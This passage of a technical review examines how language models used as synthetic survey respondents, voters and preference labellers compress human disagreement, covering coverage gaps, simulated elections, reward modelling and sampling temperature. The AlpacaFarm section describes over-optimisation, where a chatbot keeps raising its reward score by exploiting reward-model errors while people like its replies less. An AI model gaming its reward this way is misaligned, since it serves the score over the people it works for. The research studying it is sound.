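Models can also get wrong which groups disagree most. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested whether the groups that disagree most with each other in human data also do so in a model's answers. A faithful model would show a strong positive correlation, but GPT-4o's was −0.37 for opinions about the look of websites, and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model's was about −0.30 for moral dilemmas. So models that exaggerate political differences can still miss disagreements on other topics.

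### Missing combinations of opinions

Someone can belong to a minority without holding a single rare opinion, if few other people combine the same common ones.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, introduced the respondent coverage gap to measure how well a synthetic sample covers such people. They describe each respondent by their answers to 100 questions, and the distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. The calculation has three steps:

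1. For each real person, find the most similar synthetic respondent and record the distance.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only the worst-covered 5% of people exceed.
3. Divide it by the same figure calculated with the most similar other real person instead of a synthetic one.

The result is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't count how many people lack a counterpart. A value of 1 means that the synthetic sample covers people as well as a second human sample would, and higher values mean worse coverage. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on US data from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, comparing 100 people with 100 synthetic respondents in each of several hundred demographic groups. They also tested simple statistical models that they had fitted to the human answers:

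| | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real shares plus correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Two types of respondent, each with its own shares | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Real shares, each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| The six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six language models did worse than the method that draws each answer independently, which ignores the links between a person's opinions. The comparison favors the statistical methods, because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to cover, while the language models received only demographic facts. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, slightly beat the independent method in a smaller test on the election data. No language model in any setting beat the method that also reproduces correlations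 between answers.

Measuring in the other direction, from each synthetic respondent to the nearest real person, shows how coverage fails. Three of the models produced respondents who were unusually close to real people but clustered around typical ones, so unusual people had no close match. On the election data, the other three produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample. Adjusting the models' answers to match the human shares on each question lowered the gap to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the World Values Survey, still above the 1.04 for the method with correlations. The adjustment therefore restored minority answers but did not fully restore the combinations in which real people hold them.

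Larger samples narrow the gap only slowly. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 people, the gap for three of the models on the World Values Survey was still between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent answers had reached 1.00. Extending the trend, Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that these models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 respondents per group to match the coverage of 100 real people. That may be too few, because the improvement was slowing as the samples grew.

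## Group decisions and preference labels

When a synthetic sample loses the minority inside each group, a different side can win the vote. Suppose group A makes up 60% of voters and 55% of it prefers proposal X, while group B makes up the other 40% and 20% of it prefers X:

| | Share of voters | Prefer X | Votes for X, as a share of all votes | The same if everyone gives their group's most common answer |
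|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 55% | 33% | 60% |
| Group B | 40% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 41% | 60% |

X loses among human voters but wins comfortably in the synthetic sample, even though the sample gets the majority right in both groups. The error arises because the sample leaves out minorities of different sizes. A's opponents of X are 27% of all voters and B's supporters of X are only 8%, so leaving out both gives X an extra 19 points. The US Electoral College can reverse a result in the same way, because nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who comes first.

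Milder compression needn't change the winner. If a model squares the shares within each group and rescales them, X gets 38% overall, and with fourth powers it gets 42%. X wins only once its support in group A exceeds 83%, which requires a power slightly above eight. X's overall share can therefore stay close to the correct figure while answers within each group become much more uniform.

### Which decisions are safe

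When a model leaves out the less common answers, this does not affect decisions that need only the most common answer in each group. For example, a charity that wants to send each age group its favorite appeal does not need to know the runners-up. The overall winner is also unaffected if the same answer is the most common in every group, because it is then the most common overall, whatever the groups' sizes. Both cases assume that the model gets each group's most common answer right.

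The spread of opinion within groups matters when the groups disagree and their votes are added up, or when a rule depends on more than who comes first. If 55% of every group supports a constitutional change that needs two thirds, the change fails among people but passes unanimously in a synthetic sample where every respondent gives the majority answer. Or suppose 40% of voters put X first, 35% put Y first and 25% put Z first, and Z's supporters prefer Y to X. X wins if only first choices count, but Y wins a runoff by 60% to 40%. If every synthetic respondent votes for X, X wins without a runoff. Proportional seat shares and estimates of how many people would buy a niche product also depend on the size of minorities.

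### Simulated elections

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested how close models come to voting in blocks. They used 10,912 records of people who voted for one of the two main candidates in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. Each profile listed the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predicted each person's vote from these profiles.

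In one test on the 2020 data, the profile contained a single attribute. Claude gave the same answer in all 20 repetitions for each group, so the whole group supported one candidate. The simulated gap between men and women was 100 points, 18.1 times the real gap, which implies a real gap of about 5.5 points. With the full profile, the simulated gap fell to 3.6 times the real gap.

These errors partly cancel in the total. For 2016, Claude's Democratic share was 9.4 points too low among men and 8.6 points too high among women, but the overall share was off by about 0.1 point. For 2020, it was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, and the overall share was 3.1 points too low. That shifts the margin between the candidates by about 6 points, enough to change the winner of a close election. Claude still predicted 82 to 85% of individual votes correctly in each election.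 Asking again didn't help, because Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people.

The gender label caused much of this. When Qi and colleagues removed it from the 2020 profiles, Claude's gender gap fell from 3.6 to 1.3 times the real one, with no significant loss of accuracy. Removing race instead moved Claude's predicted Democratic share among Black voters from within a point of the real share to 18.5 points below it. Including an attribute that strongly predicts votes keeps group averages accurate, but including a weak predictor tends to make the model exaggerate group differences.

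Assigning each persona its most likely vote causes limited error in US presidential elections, because ideology and race strongly predict how people vote. The error can be much larger when the traits in the persona are weak predictors of the vote.

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, tested such a case with Turkish participants in the World Values Survey. The personas described each participant's values but not their party preference, and models predicted how each person had voted in a past national election. The largest party won 42.6% of the actual vote but 88.0% of the simulated vote, and every model tested concentrated votes on it in the same way. The total variation distance, which is the share of votes that would have to change party to make the two results match, was 0.454. This equals the largest party's excess of 45.4 points, so no other party gained vote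 share in the simulation.

Özkan argues that the survey didn't record the factors that decide the vote, such as identity and feelings about the candidates, so supporters of two ideologically distinct parties look almost the same in their values. This explains why a model can't distinguish the two parties' voters, but it doesn't by itself explain the 88%. If the model had drawn each vote at the true rates for people with such values, the totals would have been right even if values were unrelated to the vote. The model most likely produced the landslide by assigning the same best guess to everyone with similar values.

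The simulation predicted the right winner. But if seats were proportional to votes, the party would lack a majority with 42.6% of the vote, while with 88% it could pass measures that need two thirds.

When Özkan asked the model directly for the national vote shares, the distance from the official result was 0.051, compared with 0.095 for people's own reports of their vote. But the election result was well known before the model's training data ended. Özkan therefore treats the match as recall, and it is not evidence that the method could predict a new election.

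### Choosing whom to target

Chen and colleagues say the most common use of synthetic respondents is to find out which group of customers is keenest on something. They extended their comparison of group gaps to check whether a marketing team relying on synthetic respondents would target the right segment, the one with the largest share of answers at the high end of the scale.

All four models exaggerated the gaps between segments, typically two- to fourfold. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, it picked the wrong segment in 50% of cases on the US questions and 72% on the international ones. Chen and colleagues also counted invented splits, cases where the real segments differed by at most 10 points but the model's segments differed by at least 25. On the international questions, these made up 28% of cases for Sonnet and up to 41% for other models. A team acting on such a split would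 run separate campaigns for groups with similar preferences.

The share of wrong choices is hard to judge without a benchmark. A random pick is wrong half the time with two segments and 75% of the time with four, so 72% may be little better than guessing for some characteristics. A wrong pick also matters little if the best segments are nearly tied. If 40% of one segment and 38% of another like a product, choosing the second lowers that share by only two percentage points.

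With only about 100 synthetic respondents per question, chance would also produce some invented splits. If three equal segments held identical views and half of each answered at the high end, samples of 33 per segment would show a gap of 25 points about one time in ten. Chen and colleagues found rates well above that, and the exaggerated gaps point in the same direction.

### Two studies of participatory budgeting

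In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about letting models cast these votes. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLM Voting* that using models may make collective outcomes less diverse. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) conclude in *Generative AI voting* that fair voting rules withstand the models' biases.

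Yang and colleagues used the ballots of 180 students who had voted on 24 projects for Zurich with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. They had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 each cast 180 ballots on the same list. When voters could approve any number of projects, students approved anywhere from two to all 24, while the number GPT-4 approved clustered narrowly around a median of five.

Each synthetic ballot with exactly five choices was compared with a student's using the Jaccard similarity, the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one. GPT-4 scored 0.18 without personas and 0.30 with personas built from the students' own stated interests. Two random ballots would score about 0.13. The overall ranking of projects matched better. With personas, Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.54, meaning about 77% of project pairs were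 in the same order as in the students' ranking.

The personas also influenced GPT-4's votes too strongly. Students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4 gave an even larger share. Yang and colleagues suggest that people also consider what is good for the community. Raising the temperature made the ballots more varied but less like the students'.

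Majumdar and colleagues studied a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau and the same three US presidential elections. In Aarau, individual simulated ballots again matched people's ballots poorly, with consistency averaging 5.7% in the actual vote and 28% in a survey held before it. Consistency averaged 84.5% in the US elections, which had only two options.

Majumdar and colleagues then compared the winning projects chosen by synthetic and human ballots under different rules. The usual rule, utilitarian greedy, funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Under equal shares and a related proportional rule, the two sets of winners were 69.9% consistent on average, 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy. Equal shares usually funds more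 and cheaper projects, and longer lists of winners overlap more easily. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models reproduce individual ballots poorly. Yang and colleagues ranked projects by total votes or points, much as the utilitarian greedy rule does, and Majumdar and colleagues also found weaker agreement under that rule. Their more encouraging result comes mainly from using a different rule to pick winners from the ballots.

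An example shows why the rule makes such a difference. Suppose 100 voters share a budget of 100,000 francs, so each controls 1,000. Under equal shares, a project that costs 10,000 needs only ten supporters with unspent shares. If synthetic ballots cut its support from 40 voters to 15, it can still win, although it would fall far down a list ordered by popularity. Majumdar and colleagues give much the same explanation. In Aarau, equal shares kept 84% of the winning projects even when 80% of the voters abstained. If the winners change so little when most voters abstain, they will also change little when a model replaces the voters, so agreement on the winners is weak evidence that the model voted as people would.

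A fair rule also cannot restore an opinion that is missing from the ballots. If 12 of the 100 voters want a project costing 10,000 francs, equal shares can fund it. If no synthetic respondent holds that opinion, the project gets no votes and loses under any rule. For this reason, Qi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Aarau study, distinguish errors that vary at random from voter to voter from errors that a whole group shares. Adding up ballots cancels only the first kind.

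Synthetic ballots can be more useful when they supplement real ones. Majumdar and colleagues simulated low turnout in Aarau and had a model vote for the people who stayed away. Replacing abstainers who had little interest in politics recovered up to 50% more of the lost consistency than replacing randomly chosen voters did. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) describes models further trained on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals. A random sample of people combined with these models estimated the whole group's preferences more accurately than the sample alone.

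### From agreement to a score

Chatbot training also turns many people's choices into one decision. Developers show people two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, a program that scores replies. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. Language models now make many of these comparisons.

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets it out, the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

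P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Solving for the difference gives the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of labels that favour A. If people are evenly split, the difference is 0. If 70% prefer A, it is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. If a model labels the same pair many times and chooses A in 97% of cases, the difference is ln(0.97/0.03), or 3.5. The model correctly favours A, but the difference is about four times as large as the one for people. If the labels are unanimous, no finite difference is large enough.

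Going from 70% to 97% is the same distortion as raising the shares to the fourth power, which multiplies every score gap by four. The effect on training depends on how developers use the scores. If they generate many replies and keep the highest-scoring one, compression does no harm as long as the order is right. In reinforcement learning, a penalty usually keeps the chatbot close to its starting point while training raises its score. Multiplying every gap by four has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a quarter, so the chatbot moves much further towards the majority's favourite.

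Human labels also lose information in this procedure. A 70% share could mean that everyone finds the choice hard and picks A seven times out of ten, or that 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. The score gap is 0.85 either way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two replies can't reveal how preferences are distributed among types of people, however much data there is, and that rankings of three or more are needed. Compressed labels add to this loss because they hide how large the minority was.

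### What AlpacaFarm needed to imitate people

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that missing disagreement can mislead researchers even when the labels look accurate. The project aimed to build a cheap simulator in which researchers could compare training methods before paying for human labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person, so by the usual standard GPT-4 could replace the annotators.

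But labels from the single prompt varied far too little. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as the rate at which one label differed from the majority of three others. This rate was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for the single prompt. The researchers therefore created 13 simulated annotators, using different models, prompt formats and examples, which raised the rate to 0.26. Reversing a random 25% of the labels raised it to 0.43.

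The difference showed up in over-optimisation, which happens when further training keeps raising a chatbot's score but people start to like its replies less. With human labels, the share of comparisons the chatbot won against a reference model first rose and then fell. The 13 annotators with reversed labels reproduced this pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the share never fell, so a researcher would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Dubois and colleagues suspect that disagreement among annotators makes the reward model less accurate, which gives the chatbot more errors to exploit. Over-optimisation was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the reversed labels, but reversed labels alone also seemed to produce it.

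Random reversals are a crude replacement for human disagreement. They turn a 70% preference into 60% and unanimous agreement into 75%, so no score gap can exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. They also add the same noise to an obvious choice as to a close one, whereas people disagree more about some pairs than others. Van Buuren found the same weakness in filling in ozone readings with equal noise everywhere.

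The simulator still served its main purpose, since its ranking of 11 systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking based on human labels. But the noisy labels were poor for training a chatbot that people would use. The chatbot trained on them was preferred by human judges to the reference model in 43% of comparisons, slightly below the 44% it had won before this training. It won 50% when trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% when trained on human labels. Consistent labels are therefore better for improving a chatbot on average, though varied labels better predict what training on human labels would do.

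### Matching the majority

Developers usually check a model judge by how often it agrees with the human majority. This is the same accuracy test that favours best guesses in imputation. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared how people and a model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed with each other 56% of the time, and the model agreed with the majority 72% of the time.

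The model's advantage is smaller than it looks because a majority is easier to match than an individual. On average, 65% of people sided with the majority. If the model's errors were unrelated to how divided people were, a model that matched the majority 72% of the time would agree with a randomly chosen person about 57% of the time (0.72 × 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.35), which is about as often as another person does.

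The human majority also depends on who does the labelling. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested three model judges on replies that experts and paid crowd workers had both compared. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

Model judges' verdicts need to be compared with human labels even when the models agree with each other. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight model judges compared chatbot replies that contained advertising and could choose either reply or a tie. Two judges gave the same overall verdict in about 70% of cases, but the majority verdict of all eight matched the human label only about half the time.

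### Predicting where people disagree

A model judge would be more useful if it could at least tell which items divide people, and recent work shows that models partly can. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 models coded 100 texts from each study using the same written rules.

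They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that apply a label. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, it averaged 0.075 on texts that all three coders coded identically and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. The models therefore disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders.

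The models still disagreed only a little. A value of 0.25 corresponds to about two dissenters among 13 models, while a two-to-one split among three human coders scores 0.44. This comparison is rough because three coders are too few to measure how divided people in general would be. The variety also came from 13 different models, and repeated answers from a single model were a less dependable signal.

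Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer rules can't resolve disagreement about taste in the same way, because two people can understand what a "better" reply means and still want different ones.

Models are worse at predicting how much people disagree about which chatbot reply they prefer than about what counts as hate speech. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on human labels for hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies. They asked each model what percentage of people would choose a label, then correlated the variance implied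 by its answer with the variance of the human labels. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was about 0.36 to 0.37 for hate speech and 0.14 to 0.18 for chatbot preferences.

Ni and colleagues also selected items where the smaller side held between a third and half of the labels. On the chatbot preferences, the best result for any language model missed the human share by an average of 18 percentage points. Someone who knew only that people were divided could have guessed 50% every time and never missed by more than 17 points. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels missed by an average of 9 points.

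Training models to reason on problems with one checkable answer, such as those in mathematics and programming, seemed to make them worse on divisive items. On these items, models trained on human feedback came closer to the human shares than comparable reasoning models in 82% of 50 matched comparisons. In a sample of 40 items, Ni and colleagues found that the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the others considered people's different backgrounds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the difference may have changed.

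Models sometimes err towards too much uncertainty. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), annotators could choose either of two answers or "hard to say". For most models, the most common mismatch was a "hard to say" from the model and a definite answer from the person. Offering that option can produce doubt where individual people have none, and it doesn't show how many people favor each answer.

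Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to decide which texts people should review. This requires only a rough ordering of texts from clear to contentious, which the models in their study could provide. Setting the reward gap for a pair of chatbot replies requires the actual share of people who prefer each reply, and the preference results suggest that this share still has to come from human labels.

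## Raising the sampling temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest proposed fix for compressed answers, because it only requires changing one number in the software that calls the model. It usually makes repeated answers to the same prompt more varied, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it makes a synthetic sample more like a human one.

### How temperature changes the probabilities

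A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each possible next token i, it computes a score zᵢ called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature T:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

At temperature 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature T has the same effect as raising those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. At temperature 2 the power is one half, so the probabilities become their square roots, 0.985, 0.141 and 0.100. Dividing these by their total, 1.226, gives 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08.

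Sampling at temperature T changes the ratio between two options' probabilities from pᵢ/pⱼ to (pᵢ/pⱼ)^(1/T). As T grows, the exponent approaches zero and every ratio approaches 1, so the probability of each of the three answers approaches a third. As T approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit and the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. A ratio above 1 stays above 1 at every temperature between these limits, so the order of the options never changes.

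Raising the temperature can exactly reverse compression only if the model distorts the true shares by raising them to a power. In an earlier example, a model raised shares of 60%, 32% and 8% to the fourth power. Sampling at temperature 4 takes the fourth roots and restores the original shares. A single temperature works for every question and persona only if the power is the same for all of them.

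### What one setting cannot correct

Raising the temperature doesn't change how answers rank by probability, so it can't correct a wrong majority. In Verasight's healthcare question, a higher temperature could restore some of the "always" answers missing among people on low incomes, but if "sometimes" is each persona's most probable answer, "always" will remain less probable.

A single temperature also can't suit both questions on which people agree and questions on which they don't, unless the model's probabilities are already flatter where people disagree more. Suppose a model gives the three answers to each of two questions probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. On the first question, people split 95%, 3% and 2%, so a temperature of 1 is about right. On the second, they split 50%, 30% and 20%, and matching that takes a temperature of about 6, which gives 50%, 26% and 23%. Using 6 for both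 would produce the same split on the first question, where people mostly agree.

On a rating scale, a higher temperature also tends to pull the mean towards the middle. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, propose a correction that multiplies each flattened probability by e^(βr), where r is the number of the answer on the scale, and chooses β so that the mean returns to its original value. Here is an invented five-point example, with the shares rounded:

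| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 4% | 90% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 2.05 | 0.46 |
| Temperature 2 | 13% | 61% | 13% | 6% | 6% | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 2, mean restored | 19% | 65% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.05 | 0.81 |

Sampling at temperature 2 without the correction doubles the standard deviation but shifts the mean by more than a quarter of a point. The correction keeps the mean unchanged and still raises the standard deviation by three quarters. Because it also preserves any error in the mean, it reduces compression but not bias.

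The pull towards the middle isn't always harmful, since a model's mean may already be too extreme. When Abels and colleagues lowered the temperature below 1, the error in country means grew for every type of prompt they tried. This counts against the common practice of running synthetic surveys at or near temperature zero to make answers reproducible.

Finally, the variation added by a higher temperature is unrelated to the respondent's characteristics. Separate calls share only the persona, so a high temperature may make the same synthetic respondent unusually worried about the climate on one question and unusually relaxed about it on the next.

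### Studies that found more variety

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, the operations-management study, gives the most encouraging result. Its main temperature test used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on all nine experiments. The researchers tried nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0, each with 16 sampling set-ups, most of which excluded improbable tokens. They measured the gap to human answers with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

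Higher temperatures generally narrowed the gap. The best combination of temperature and sampling set-up for each experiment reduced it by 12% to 76% from the default. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the settings and measured the improvement using the same human answers.

The share of runs that returned usable numbers often dropped sharply above temperature 1.5, even though the software allowed three attempts at each answer. This happens because raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of all tokens, including those that aren't valid answers. Suppose 100,000 invalid tokens equally share a millionth of the probability, and the valid answers split the rest 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, as before. One call in a million fails at temperature 1, and about one in five fails at temperature 2. Failures are rarer in practice because real models spread the leftover probability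 less evenly, and excluding improbable tokens before the draw prevents most failures.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* found the same trade-off with group personas. Higher temperatures increased the variance and left fewer questions on which all the answers were the same, but they also produced more invalid answers. The researchers settled on 0.9.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, found a smaller benefit. They gave three commercial chatbots (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) information about 19 after-school programme staff, with interview transcripts in some prompts, and had the chatbots fill in a 15-item questionnaire on motivation to exercise. The chatbots' answers varied more at temperature 0.5 than at 0, but in every condition they varied much less than people's answers.

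This was not a test of flattening, however, because temperature 0.5 squares the model's probabilities, making them more concentrated than at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues went no higher because settings such as 0.7 produced chatty replies that were hard to use as survey answers. In their abstract, they also credit low temperature with better agreement between models and people, but the temperature effect they report is on agreement among the three chatbots, whose average correlation was 0.91 at temperature 0 and 0.89 at 0.5.

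In their participatory-budgeting study, Yang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. When they raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.5, the average dissimilarity between two ballots (one minus the Jaccard similarity) rose from 0.44 to 0.67. The agreement between GPT-4's ranking of the projects and the students' ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, fell from 0.39 to 0.37.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between diversity and accuracy, though they also suggest 1.5 as a reasonable balance. The loss in accuracy is tiny, since with 24 projects a fall of 0.02 in τ means that only about three of the 276 pairs of projects switched order. The formula also gives reason to expect a small change, because flattening leaves the order of the options at each draw unchanged. The bigger problem is that no temperature raised τ above 0.39. Some settings produced ballots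 about as varied as the students', but those ballots did not closely match what the students wanted.

### Studies that found almost no change

Özkan found that the SD ratio of the Turkish sample stayed near 0.5 at all temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, but reports this in one sentence and doesn't specify which of the paper's models was tested. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, likewise found that means and standard deviations hardly changed across three temperatures in a simulation of a European survey about AI. Their outcomes were indices that combine several answers, which makes them less sensitive to temperature. If an index averages four answers with independent noise of equal size, the noise in the index has a quarter of the variance of the noise in each answer.

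In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". At temperature 1, the model gave the top rating of 5 in all 2,400 of its answers to sentences with "only", while people's ratings averaged 4.31. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, the model's ratings changed very little across temperatures from 0 to 2.

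*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports that changing the temperature also failed to fix the opposite problem. Simulated preferences between designs were too evenly spread, and lowering the temperature to 0.2 didn't make them more decisive. If the spread had come from random sampling, that setting would have raised every probability to the fifth power and turned a 60% to 40% split into 88% to 12%. The spread therefore probably came from something else, such as how the prompt described the people.

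### Why the results differ

One reason is that some models start with far more concentrated probabilities than others. In Jang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, the odds of the first choice over the second ranged from about 40 to 1 to more than a million to 1. With two options, the effect of temperature depends heavily on where in this range a model starts:

| Odds of first over second option | First option's share at temperature 1 | At temperature 2 | Temperature needed for a 70/30 split |
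|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 67% | 1.6 |
| 40 to 1 | 97.6% | 86% | 4.4 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 97% | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 16.3 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 visibly changes the first two rows and barely changes the last. Llama's 2,400 identical ratings suggest that the other ratings had a combined average probability below about 0.13%, which is close to the third row. Özkan's highest temperature was 1.3, at which even the 97% answer in the first example would fall only to 93%.

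The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026), which asked three models for the first word that came to mind after each of 490 cue words. The study repeated each prompt 100 times at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2, and compared the replies with those of 100 people per cue.

People gave 30 different words in response to the cue "beach". At temperature 1, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave 17, an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave four, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen answered "sand" every time. Across all the cues, Mistral and Llama came close to human variety at temperature 2, while Qwen barely changed. As the replies became more varied, they also became less typical of what people say. The models differ in more than how concentrated their answers are, but they were tested with the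 same task, prompts and temperatures.

The studies also measured different kinds of variance. Raising the temperature increases within-persona variance, but it can reduce between-persona variance, because each persona's average answer tends to move towards the same midpoint. Suppose half the personas in a sample say yes with probability 0.97 and the other half with probability 0.03:

| | Within-persona variance | Between-persona variance | Total |
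|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.029 | 0.221 | 0.25 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.25 |

Raising the temperature can more than quadruple the variance of repeated answers to one persona's prompt with no apparent effect on the SD ratio of the whole sample. The studies that found clear increases mostly looked at repeated answers to the same prompt. GPT-4's ballots, for example, came from a test without personas. Özkan and D'Ecclesiis et al. instead measured the spread across a sample of differently described people.

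Özkan gives a related explanation: the missing variation lies between personas, while temperature affects only the draw within a call. Temperature can't reliably supply missing differences between personas, but Özkan doesn't report variation between and within personas separately. Suchecki and Florès did so for other models and found too much variation between personas and too little within them. Concentrated probabilities and a narrow range of temperatures may be enough to explain Özkan's result.

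In a sample like theirs, a higher temperature would move both parts of the variance in the right direction. In the invented example, the persona's share of the variance falls from 88% to 49%. But flattening the answer distributions shrinks real differences between groups as well as exaggerated ones.

### Links between answers

Even if a higher temperature gives each question the right spread, the relationships between answers can get worse. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, built each persona from one real person's answers to a psychological questionnaire and had the model fill in a different one. They then compared the correlation between the two questionnaires with the true correlation in a panel of 2,058 people. For six pairs of questionnaires, with 40 personas per pair, they raised the temperature in two steps above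 each model's default. The average error in the correlation grew at each step:

| | Default temperature | Error at default | 0.2 higher | 0.4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.8 | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

With only 40 personas, a single correlation can easily be off by 0.15 through chance, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The consistent rise in all three models is harder to attribute to chance. Independent noise weakens correlations. If it raised the variance of the synthetic scores by half, a correlation of 0.45 would fall to 0.37. This would increase the error where the correlation was already too weak but reduce it where the correlation was too strong. Lee and Wang report the size of the errors but not their direction, so it is unclear whether noise caused the rise.

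They also show that answers can have a similar variance to people's but be less varied. Given no personal information, Llama placed 60% of its answers to a six-item questionnaire on the midpoint of a five-point scale and the rest at the two ends. The variance was similar to people's, but the entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread over the categories, was 1.24 bits compared with 2.20 for people. Changing the temperature didn't fix this. Giving the model a real person's answers to one other questionnaire raised the entropy to 2.01 bits with no change in temperature.

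### Fitting the temperature to human answers

Researchers can choose the temperature that brings a model's probabilities closest to a known distribution of human answers. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) did this for 18 models in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, using about 1,050 multiple-choice test questions and the share of students who had picked each option. Larger models needed higher temperatures because they put almost all their probability on one answer.

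Säuberli and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each model and each set of questions, then tested it on those same questions, so their results show the most that adjusting the temperature could achieve. They compared the models with a simple rule that gives the correct option the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. Only a few very large models significantly beat this rule, and only on one set of English reading questions. The models couldn't predict which wrong answers attract students, and adjusting the temperature can't add that information.

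Their results also show why a single temperature works poorly for easy and hard questions together. The models' confidence was only a rough guide to how much students' answers varied. On the set of questions where the models did best, the correlation between the probability a model assigned to the correct answer and the share of students who chose it was between 0.32 and 0.56, and it was weaker on most other sets.

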